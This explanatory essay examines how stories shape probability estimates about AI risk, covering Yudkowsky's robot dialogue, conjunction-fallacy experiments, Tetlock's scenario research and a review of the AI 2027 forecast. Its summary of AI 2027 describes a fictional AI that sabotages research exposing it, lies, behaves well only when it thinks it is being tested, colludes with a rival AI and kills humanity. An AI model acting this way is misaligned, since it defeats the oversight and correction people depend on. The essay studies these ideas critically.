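The second work is "On Fleshling Safety", a dialogue of about 23,000 words that Yudkowsky says is best considered nonfiction in a fictional frame. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, discuss the soft creatures that have evolved on a planet where Trapaucius once released simple self-replicating chemicals. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, the creatures had hand axes and bows. Klurl is alarmed, but Trapaucius assures him that they couldn't possibly build a nuclear weapon so soon, since their bodies don't produce enough energy to turn a centrifuge by hand. Klurl replies that a clever creature with weak hands would find another source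 of power.

The robots then argue about whether the creatures will turn out "korrigible". AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Trapaucius is sure they will, but Klurl thinks this is one narrow possibility among a vast number. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was writing for people who still think that training an AI towards some behaviour gives it a reason to have the motives they want. In his view, many different motives would fit the same training.

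One critic accused him of generalising from fictional evidence. In the critic's parody, two characters wait for a machine to display a random number. Twoicus fears it will be 8,888,888,888. Oneicus gives worse and worse reasons why it won't be, and ends up insisting that it will be 147. The machine then displays 8,888,888,888 and Twoicus looks wise, although he had only shown that Oneicus's reasons were silly, not that there was any reason to expect that number. Klurl similarly keeps picking examples that turn out to be correct, and readers are impressed because they live on Earth and know what the creatures will build.

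A defender answered that Klurl never claims to know what they will find, only that Trapaucius is too confident. At one point Klurl remarks that it's sometimes possible to do better by saying "I don't know". Yudkowsky had said that an author can't use those words, though a character evidently can. The defender added that people really went from bows to nuclear weapons, so the examples weren't fictional. On this view, Yudkowsky had chosen perhaps the only kind of example that avoids the fallacy.

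The defender is right about the argument over bombs. Trapaucius says that something is impossible, so one real case refutes him. But for the argument about motives, the dialogue has to show that Trapaucius resembles the people Yudkowsky disagrees with, and another commenter doubted that he does. Trapaucius thinks korrigibility is the natural way for any mind to think, whereas people who trust Claude generally say that Anthropic trained it to follow instructions and that this training will carry over to new situations well enough for their purposes. They may be wrong, but refuting Trapaucius doesn't show that they are. One reader also doubted that many people remained who didn't already agree but could be convinced by a science fiction dialogue of that length.

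The critic and the defender then tried to say when a story is fair. The critic offered a story in which somebody prays and then wins the lottery. Prayers and lottery wins both happen, but the story is still fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender agreed, and offered a story in which somebody fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. That seems fair, because it's roughly what happens to people who take woodworking classes. So to tell whether a story is fair, we need to know how often things turn out that way in reality, and we can't learn that from the story.

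We have a fair idea of how things usually turn out in woodworking, but our own planet is the only case we have of one on which a new kind of mind appears. Trapaucius had seeded only one Earth with simple life, and as another commenter pointed out, somebody who seeded a great many might find that very few ever produced a technological civilisation.

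## Experiments on stories and probability estimates

Yudkowsky's complaint that people reason from *The Terminator* rests on anecdotes from his own conversations. Psychologists have been testing a more general version of it since the 1970s by giving people an invented sequence of events and measuring how likely those events then seem. Most of the sequences are only a sentence or two long and few involve AI, so the experiments apply to films and novels about AI only by analogy. But they do distinguish how believable a story feels (its narrative plausibility) from how probable its events are.

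### A break in relations and an invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered questions about the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

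The second figure should have been the lower one. Every future that contains both events also contains the break, and some futures contain the break without the invasion. So for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken the shorter version to mean a break without an invasion, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

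Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students in British Columbia. Students who estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave an average of 2.2%, while those who estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood gave an average of 3.1%. The forecasters in Istanbul put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

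In each pair, the added event supplies a cause. A break in relations would be quite likely if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that probability is easier to judge than the probability of both events happening. Tversky and Kahneman think people's answer to the easier question raises their estimate for the harder one, rather than simply replacing it.

Adding a motive has much the same effect. Another group of students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When it said he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The longer statement can't be more likely than the shorter one, because it excludes killings for other reasons,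 such as revenge or self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and doesn't immediately come to mind. Crime novelists probably look for motives with the same three qualities.

The Polish result also has a more charitable reading. Perhaps few of the forecasters who were asked only about a diplomatic break thought of Poland, and the longer question reminded the others of the most likely way a break could happen. In that case, 0.47% may have been a sensible estimate and 0.14% too low. Tversky and Kahneman suggest something similar. They describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen, and suspect that the effect for oil was smaller because anyone who pictures a huge fall in consumption thinks of prices anyway. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment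 which one to correct.

If the scenario suggested a possibility that readers had overlooked, it was useful, and they should raise their estimate for the ending, however it comes about. Someone who finishes a novel about an AI takeover and now gives its version of events a 5% chance must give AI takeover in general at least a 5% chance. They should also ask whether the novel gave them a reason to raise their estimate or only made a takeover easier to imagine.

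Reminding people of a cause can't explain every case, though, because some people make the error even when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58% of them. In another group, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and only 29% made the error.

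### Linda, and whether the problem is the wording

The most famous of these questions is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. They concluded that people were judging by resemblance, which they call the representativeness heuristic. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so people judge the former more probable. Tversky and Kahneman add that the heuristic generally favours outcomes that make good stories.

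Critics thought the wording might explain the results. In ordinary English, "and" sometimes joins two groups into a larger one, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party and means everyone in either group. A person who understood "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested people without using the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked 59 people whether they would rather bet on the sequence red, green, red, red, red or on the same sequence followed by a green. Any run of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But 63% chose the longer, presumably because the extra green made it look more like the result of rolling a mostly green die.

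Wording matters a great deal when people can count cases. In one version of the heart attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. That fell to 11% among students who first had to say how many of the 100 were over 55. It's easy to picture 100 men, some of whom have had heart attacks, and to see that those who are also over 55 are part of that group.

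The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that asking about frequencies can reduce and even eliminate such errors. Kahneman and Tversky answered that counting helps people who see both statements, because it shows them the rule, but that people who see only one still judge by resemblance. Ralph Hertwig then ran a study in Munich that showed each student only one version. On average, the students expected 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda to be bank tellers, 337 to be "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 to be "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Changing two or three words removed the effect. Nearly a third of those who saw the ambiguous phrase with "and" asked the experimenter what it meant.

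Kahneman and Hertwig decided to settle the matter together instead of exchanging papers. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, call this an adversarial collaboration. The two agreed on the tests, and Barbara Mellers refereed and collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description of interest. They did the same for James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter, who resembles an artist much more than a Republican. Kahneman accepted Hertwig's proposed phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", as a fair test, but he expected it to still produce the conjunction effect, while Hertwig did not.

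Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with 1,032 people. The researchers had published their plan in advance. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 from all four experiments.

| Description | 2001, first (one other item) | 2001, second (no other items) | 2001, third (five other items) | 2021 (no other items) |
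|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In the first experiment, the description of Linda produced the effect with both phrases, and the description of James produced it with neither. Each participant had also estimated one unrelated group, such as high school teachers, and Hertwig thought this might have distorted the comparison. He proposed a second experiment without the unrelated group. In that experiment, his phrase removed the effect, but the plain "and" did not. Kahneman suspected that people become more analytical when they judge one description by itself, so he proposed a third experiment in which participants first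 ranked five other groups. The effect came back with both phrases for both characters. The second and third experiments each supported the man who had proposed it, and the two still disagreed.

The 2021 study left out the other groups, as Hertwig's experiment did, which should have favoured his position. But for Linda, the estimates roughly doubled with either phrase, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found no sign that an ambiguous "and" contributed to this. For James, the combined descriptions got slightly lower estimates than "Republicans", as they should. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

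People sometimes find a more detailed description more probable, and the word "and" doesn't fully explain why. Nobody can yet predict which descriptions will have this effect. These experiments also don't measure how common the error is in daily life, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed their problems to produce it.

Someone reading a novel is like the forecasters who saw only the longer question. The reader sees one detailed course of events, without a separate statement of the ending alone to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about doctors, judges and political analysts, who concentrate on one event and rarely have reason to compare it with a broader one.

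Readers could use the counting trick themselves by imagining 100 planets like ours that build advanced AI. They could estimate the number where people lose control of it, and then the number where people lose control in the way the novel describes. They would be unlikely to give a higher number for the second. The exercise keeps the two guesses consistent, but it doesn't make either one accurate, because there are no actual planets to count.

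### Imagining one outcome, or many

In the first experiment in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. The students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning.

Both groups were predicting the same election, and students could be asked to imagine a Carter victory just as easily whether he was going to win or lose. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so imagining a victory should not have changed anyone's prediction. Students who changed theirs made the same mistake as someone who expects rain because a neighbour put it in a short story, though the students had made up the story themselves.

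Earlier researchers had found that explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely, and they attributed this to the causes people think up. Carroll thought the reason might be simpler. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and anything we have just imagined comes to mind easily. To demonstrate the heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and the students listed 6.4 on average. They listed only 2.9 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also fits that description. When other students estimated how many of each would appear in four pages of a novel, their typical answers were 13.4 and 4.7.

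Imagining an event can change both how likely people think it is and what they do. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and afterwards they thought the event they had imagined was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use an evocative story to make people care about a possible future without also changing how likely they think it is.

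One obvious remedy is to imagine several futures instead of one. Scenario consultants sell businesses roughly this service, on the theory that clients who picture a range of futures will be less sure of any one of them. Philip Tetlock spent nearly 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts. He tried this remedy on some of those experts and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*.

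Tetlock asked experts, among other things, whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the possible answers at first added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into many smaller scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of ill feeling. When the experts gave each scenario a probability, the total rose to 1.58 on average.

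People can easily overestimate the probability of scenarios when they consider each one in turn. In one scenario, Alberta explores closer ties with the United States, and in another, the Maritime provinces try to stay united with Ontario. Tetlock, quoted in Econlib (2006), writes that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that it becomes hard to keep all the other possibilities in view. The exercise made the experts' forecasts worse by raising their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

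The experts who normally forecast best were affected most. Tetlock calls them foxes, people who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, as opposed to hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. According to Econlib, foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible, perhaps because they knew enough to make any branch believable.

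Dividing every estimate by the total afterwards corrects the inflation only if the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After she spends an afternoon imagining ways it might break up, her estimates are 78% and 80%. Dividing both by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but the probability of a break-up has risen from 20% to 51% even though nothing has changed in Canada. Tetlock's foxes had a similar problem. Collins reports that when they adjusted their figures to add up, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to about the level of the hedgehogs.

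The hedgehogs did better here because they dismissed most of the scenarios, but that isn't always a virtue. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a theory were also more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. A firm theory seems to make people resist both misleading and useful stories, so someone who is already certain about AI, in either direction, may not be misled by a novel.

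Other experiments have results more favorable to the consultants. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported in 1995, as others had before them, that people who explain one possible outcome come to expect it. They also found that explaining a second outcome largely corrects this, as long as the second outcome is plausible, and that it needn't be the opposite of the first.

These results may not conflict with Tetlock's. Someone who has just talked herself into one outcome is overconfident, and considering a rival story reduces her overconfidence. A fox has usually considered the rival stories already, so a long list of branches gives her more than is helpful. The tasks also differ a good deal, since it is easier to compare two outcomes while explaining them than to compare many scenarios while estimating the probability of each. If this is right, another novel about AI would help a reader who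 knows only *The Terminator* but could confuse someone who has already read fifty.

People can also learn to estimate probabilities better. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course of less than an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* found that training analysts to compare competing hypotheses with the evidence didn't improve their judgements. Splitting a possibility into parts also changed their estimates. A statistical correction helped more, cutting the error by 61%. It made each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then averaged them across analysts. The invented expert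 on Canada shows why making the probabilities add up might not be enough alone, but averaging reduces the influence of one person's vividly imagined scenario.

### Steps and paths

A story with ten steps needs all ten of them to happen. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or 35%. At 80% a step it falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most readers would accept each step as very likely and be surprised by the total. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people generally overestimate how probable it is that several things will all happen, and a story encourages this by presenting them one at a time.

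So a critic can usually show that a detailed scenario about AI is improbable. What the critic can't do is move from there to the claim that its ending is improbable. Suppose there are thirty different ways for people to lose control of AI, no two of which can both happen, and each has a probability of 1%. Anyone who wrote up one of the thirty would have a story that is 99% likely to be wrong. But the probability that people lose control in one way or another is

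30 × 0.01 = 0.30,

or 30%. (If the thirty could occur together but were independent of one another, the answer would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, so it doesn't matter very much here whether they exclude each other.) Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they say that the end of their story about Sable is easier to call than the route to it. The arithmetic permits an ending to be likelier than any path to it, but it can't tell us that there are thirty paths or that each deserves 1%.

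The ten-step calculation also applies to a plan for keeping an AI system safe, with ten measures that must all work. The plan has a 35% chance of success and a 65% chance of failure. The probability that it first fails at the opening step is 10%, at the second 9%, and so on down to just under 4% at the tenth. Each of these failures is much less likely than success, although failure as a whole is nearly twice as likely. Someone who compared the stories one by one would therefore wrongly conclude that the plan would probably succeed. Tversky and Kahneman warn specifically that thinking in scenarios leads people to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, relative to one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails.

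Adding up the probabilities of many paths can inflate the total, as it did for Tetlock's foxes. People who list thirty ways for AI to go wrong will tend to overestimate the probability of each one slightly. If the right figure for each is 0.5% and they say 1%, the total is 30% when it should be 15%. It helps to list the ways things could turn out well just as carefully, and then to check that the two lists add up to 100%.

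Multiplying can go wrong too. The rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the probability of B in a world where A has already happened. People who want to show that a scenario is far-fetched often multiply the probabilities that the steps have today, as if each were a separate toss of a coin. This can make a likely outcome look almost impossible.

Say that a country loses control of its AI systems only if five things go wrong, and each seems to have an even chance. Multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But suppose that all five depend on how hard the systems are to supervise, which nobody knows yet. There is an even chance that supervision is hard, in which case each thing goes wrong with a probability of 90%, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case the figure is 10%. Each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all five is now

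0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

which is about ten times the first answer. The first failure is itself evidence that supervision is hard, so it raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%. A critic who multiplied 50% by itself five times would have learned nothing from watching the first four things go wrong.

Steps can also make later steps less likely. An early accident might frighten a government into regulating the companies, which should lower the probabilities of the later steps. When someone gives each of the six steps in *A Disneyland Without Children* a 70% chance and arrives at 12% for the whole, the accuracy of the result depends on how well they imagined each step in a world where the previous ones had occurred. That is hard to do from a list of probabilities. A story may help, because its author has to keep the earlier events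 in place while writing the later ones.

Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set limits on a probability. But they thought that using one as the main way to assess a probability could be highly misleading.

### What readers absorb from fiction

All these experiments asked people to consider events and then give a probability or a prediction. Readers of a novel aren't usually trying to forecast anything, and they may pick up beliefs from it without noticing. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested this in *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003) by having people read short stories that mentioned true and false claims about the real world in passing. In a later test of general knowledge, people who had read a false claim in a story were more likely to give it as their answer. Reading a true claim also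 made people more likely to answer correctly. People tended to believe they had known the answers before reading the stories.

It is reasonable to learn facts from fiction. Novelists invent their characters but usually take their cities, wars and rivers from life, so a reader who refused to learn any geography from novels would miss much that is true. But readers of science fiction often can't tell which parts are real. *The World Set Free* contains Soddy's real physics and an invented element called Carolinum, and to a reader in 1914 who knew no chemistry, the two must have looked equally credible. Similarly, a reader of *A Disneyland Without Children* might accept its self-sustaining AI companies as fact along with its correct satellite orbits.

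Marsh's experiment used small facts that people could have looked up, unlike beliefs about the future of AI. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to studying such beliefs in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on what Americans think of fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human control. They asked people about the science fiction they had seen, and reminded some of them of it before asking about the weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further among these heavy viewers.

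The effect of the reminder is better evidence that films affect opinion than the link with past viewing, because Young and Carpenter could decide who got a reminder but not who had spent years watching films about killer robots. People who already disliked such weapons may have been drawn to the films, or put off by them. The reminder worked mainly on people who had seen many of these films, however. Both findings also concern opposition to autonomous weapons, which is different from a probability estimate. A viewer can come away from *The Terminator* wanting a ban on these weapons without thinking a war with the machines is any more likely.

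## AI 2027: a narrative forecast scored against events

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* online in April 2025, partly so that people could check the story against events. The psychologists who asked people about floods and invasions were studying how a story changes an estimate, and seldom needed to know whether the events then happened. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might escape human control by the end of 2027. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier scenario L Rudolf L called "near-prophetic".

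Kokotajlo wrote that scenario in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The scenario got many things wrong, as the project admits, but it correctly predicted AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports to China, and single training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* therefore tests whether one good scenario is a reason to trust the same author's next one.

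### How the team built it

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND. Larsen founded a lobby group for AI policy, and Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts and, according to the website, was responsible for "the fun parts of the story".

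The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and wrote the scenario again. For the plot, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The team also published separate forecasts of computing power, how soon AI could automate coding, how fast it would improve after that, and what goals it might have.

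The team based the story on only some of these forecasts, according to Lifland in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. It did most of the computing forecast early and copied the numbers into the story. It also listed several hypotheses about an AI's goals and gave its fictional AI the most likely one. The forecasts of dates came later, when moving the story's events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. They affected the spacing of some milestones but otherwise mostly explained reasoning already in the story.

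### The plot and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever real one is ahead. In 2025 OpenBrain builds enormous data centres, while the public tries out AI agents (programs that do computer tasks on their own) that are impressive in theory but unreliable. The company concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, so a week of research produces as much progress as a week and a half would otherwise.

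In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March the company has an AI that outperforms the best human coders, and by December it has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Between those two milestones, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose it. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

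Readers choose between endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, both governments come to depend on AI advisers, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a deal between themselves. In mid-2030 the AI that results from this deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and develops safer successors from it. The world then grows rich and people settle the solar system, but the AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI ever gives up its power.

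### What the authors were predicting

*AI 2027* describes itself as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but its authors didn't expect every event in it to happen. On AXRP, Lifland says they tried to get the most important points right, including the rough dates, whether the AI would be misaligned (have goals that conflict with what people want), and how involved governments would get. They then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalls giving Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They hadn't thought much about why the AI waits until 2030 to attack.

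Even the extinction in AI 2027 is partly a detail, and readers who remember only that everybody dies may overestimate how confidently it was predicted. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50% likely to kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. He says many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story, even given the AI it describes.

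They couldn't solve this by always choosing the likeliest event. Lifland asks us to suppose that there is a 3% chance each month of something really extraordinary. A writer who picks the most probable course for every month will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. Thirty-six probable months in a row make an improbable three years. And if the writer does include an extraordinary event, critics can rightly object that this particular event is very unlikely. Lifland suspects that the team put in too few. It's a practical case of Yudkowsky's complaint that a storyteller has to pick one outcome and can't write down a probability distribution.

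AI 2027 is written as a story despite this because its writers thought people who talked about AI takeovers rarely worked out what one would look like. A concrete scenario gives critics specific claims to dispute, and writing one may help its writers notice connections they had missed. Lifland also wanted a wide audience and thought a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. He is probably right, but the experiments on imagined events suggest that this feeling can raise a reader's probability estimates without any new evidence.

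The AI 2027 team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried for some time to write a good outcome that would hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but every version needed international politics that they found unrealistic, so they kept an ending in which humanity is lucky.

That seems a real use of fiction to trace consequences, since the difficulty appeared only when they tried to fill in the steps. It is weaker as evidence about the world, because four people's failure to imagine a believable treaty may reflect their own limits as much as the prospects for treaties. They offered prizes for better scenarios.

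### Scoring the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

A pace compares two lengths of time:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it.

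For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. Counting in whole months, events by this measure moved at roughly 33% (2 ÷ 6) of the scenario's pace.

The measures gave very different results.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
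|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Combining these results takes judgement, because seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power and a simple average would largely reflect that category. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably chose to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a higher score of 75%, and their median is 84%.

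The score is mainly used to adjust the later dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project gives these dates for a constant pace. It then postponed them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

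Revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, according to a comment, apparently by one of the authors, on the blog Second Thoughts.

The same comment explains the worst result, a pace of 17% for "uplift", which is how much faster AI makes AI research. When the team wrote the story, it overestimated uplift in early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The team lowered its estimate, and by late 2025 it thought uplift had only just reached the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The 17% therefore comes mostly from a mistaken starting point and is a poor measure of how fast uplift changed afterwards.

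Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for the leading company was slightly too low. On this small sample, *AI 2027* was about as wrong as the survey on the benchmark and much more accurate on revenue. This slightly supports Kokotajlo's reliability as a forecaster, which is the only basis on which his stories could count as evidence.

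The qualitative marks deserve less weight, because the authors graded themselves and some of the predictions were easy or vague. They admit that their account of how companies train AI models was already true when they published it. One reader asked how they could grade their claim about the leading company's advantage without naming the company. The authors themselves raised a possible counterexample to another prediction. They had predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as the worst of 2023 and 2024, but a chatbot later called itself "MechaHitler". They weren't sure whether to count it, since users had prompted some of the behaviour.

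### Where the scoring stops

The later parts of AI 2027 are more important but harder to check. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After 2026 in the story, AI does much of the research that improves AI. AI 2027 estimates that the change from an AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to one better than humans at everything could be about five times faster or slower than in the story.

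A good score for 2025 therefore doesn't show that the forecast for 2030 is accurate. Somebody who thinks AI will be powerful and harmless, or who expects the trends to flatten in 2028, could have made the same predictions about revenue and benchmarks.

Scoring AI 2027 against events before the committee's vote in October 2027 can't help readers choose between its two endings, because they share the same history until then. Even if every event before the vote came true exactly as written, the likelihood ratio between extinction and the settlement of the solar system would still be 1.

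One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the related point that people can look up a benchmark score but have no comparable measurement of alignment (whether an AI's goals match what its makers intended). The story's plot makes alignment even harder to measure, because Agent-4 behaves well whenever it thinks somebody is testing it. A year in which models behaved well would therefore fit the story whether or not they were really safe.

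The score also assumes that reality is following the scenario's path at a different speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo do say that one should check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely" before estimating a pace. If they are, a pace no longer means much. For example, it would be misleading to say that a country that banned large data centres was moving at 20% of the scenario's pace, because it would have left the scenario's path.

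### The critics and the authors' replies

Critics have found the most mistakes in the model behind the dates. It relies on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When AI 2027 came out, METR had found that the time horizon was doubling every four months. The forecast that by March 2027 the scenario's AI can handle software tasks that take a person years depends on the doublings getting faster.

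A small change to that assumption makes an enormous difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If all the others do too, there will be six doublings in two years, which multiply the time horizon by 64. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, two years are enough for nearly nine, and the time horizon grows about 400-fold. After three years the figures are 512 and nearly four million. After 40 months the second curve reaches infinity, because the doubling times add up to

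4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40.

It does so whether the AI can initially do ten-minute tasks or ten-hour tasks. We can't easily tell from two years of data which curve we are on, though the curves give completely different forecasts for the following two years.

Two critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal, pointed out problems with the model. Lifland says on AXRP that both were helpful and that the team changed the model in response. By July 2025 the team had pushed back by a year and a half its median date for an AI that outperforms human coders. It also replaced a graph on the website whose curve hadn't come from the model. The correction affects the grading because the progress METR measured in 2025 ran at 104% of the pace of a curve from the model but 66% of the pace of the original curve.

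Lifland rejects what he takes to be titotal's more general argument, that this kind of forecasting has little value. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model can be too fragile to support a date and still show which assumption the date depends on. But that assumption is in an appendix, so people who read only the story see the date without it.

Other people objected to the plot. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario "way off" and makes competing predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Kokotajlo's team had asked critics for such predictions, and readers can compare the two forecasts in December 2027.

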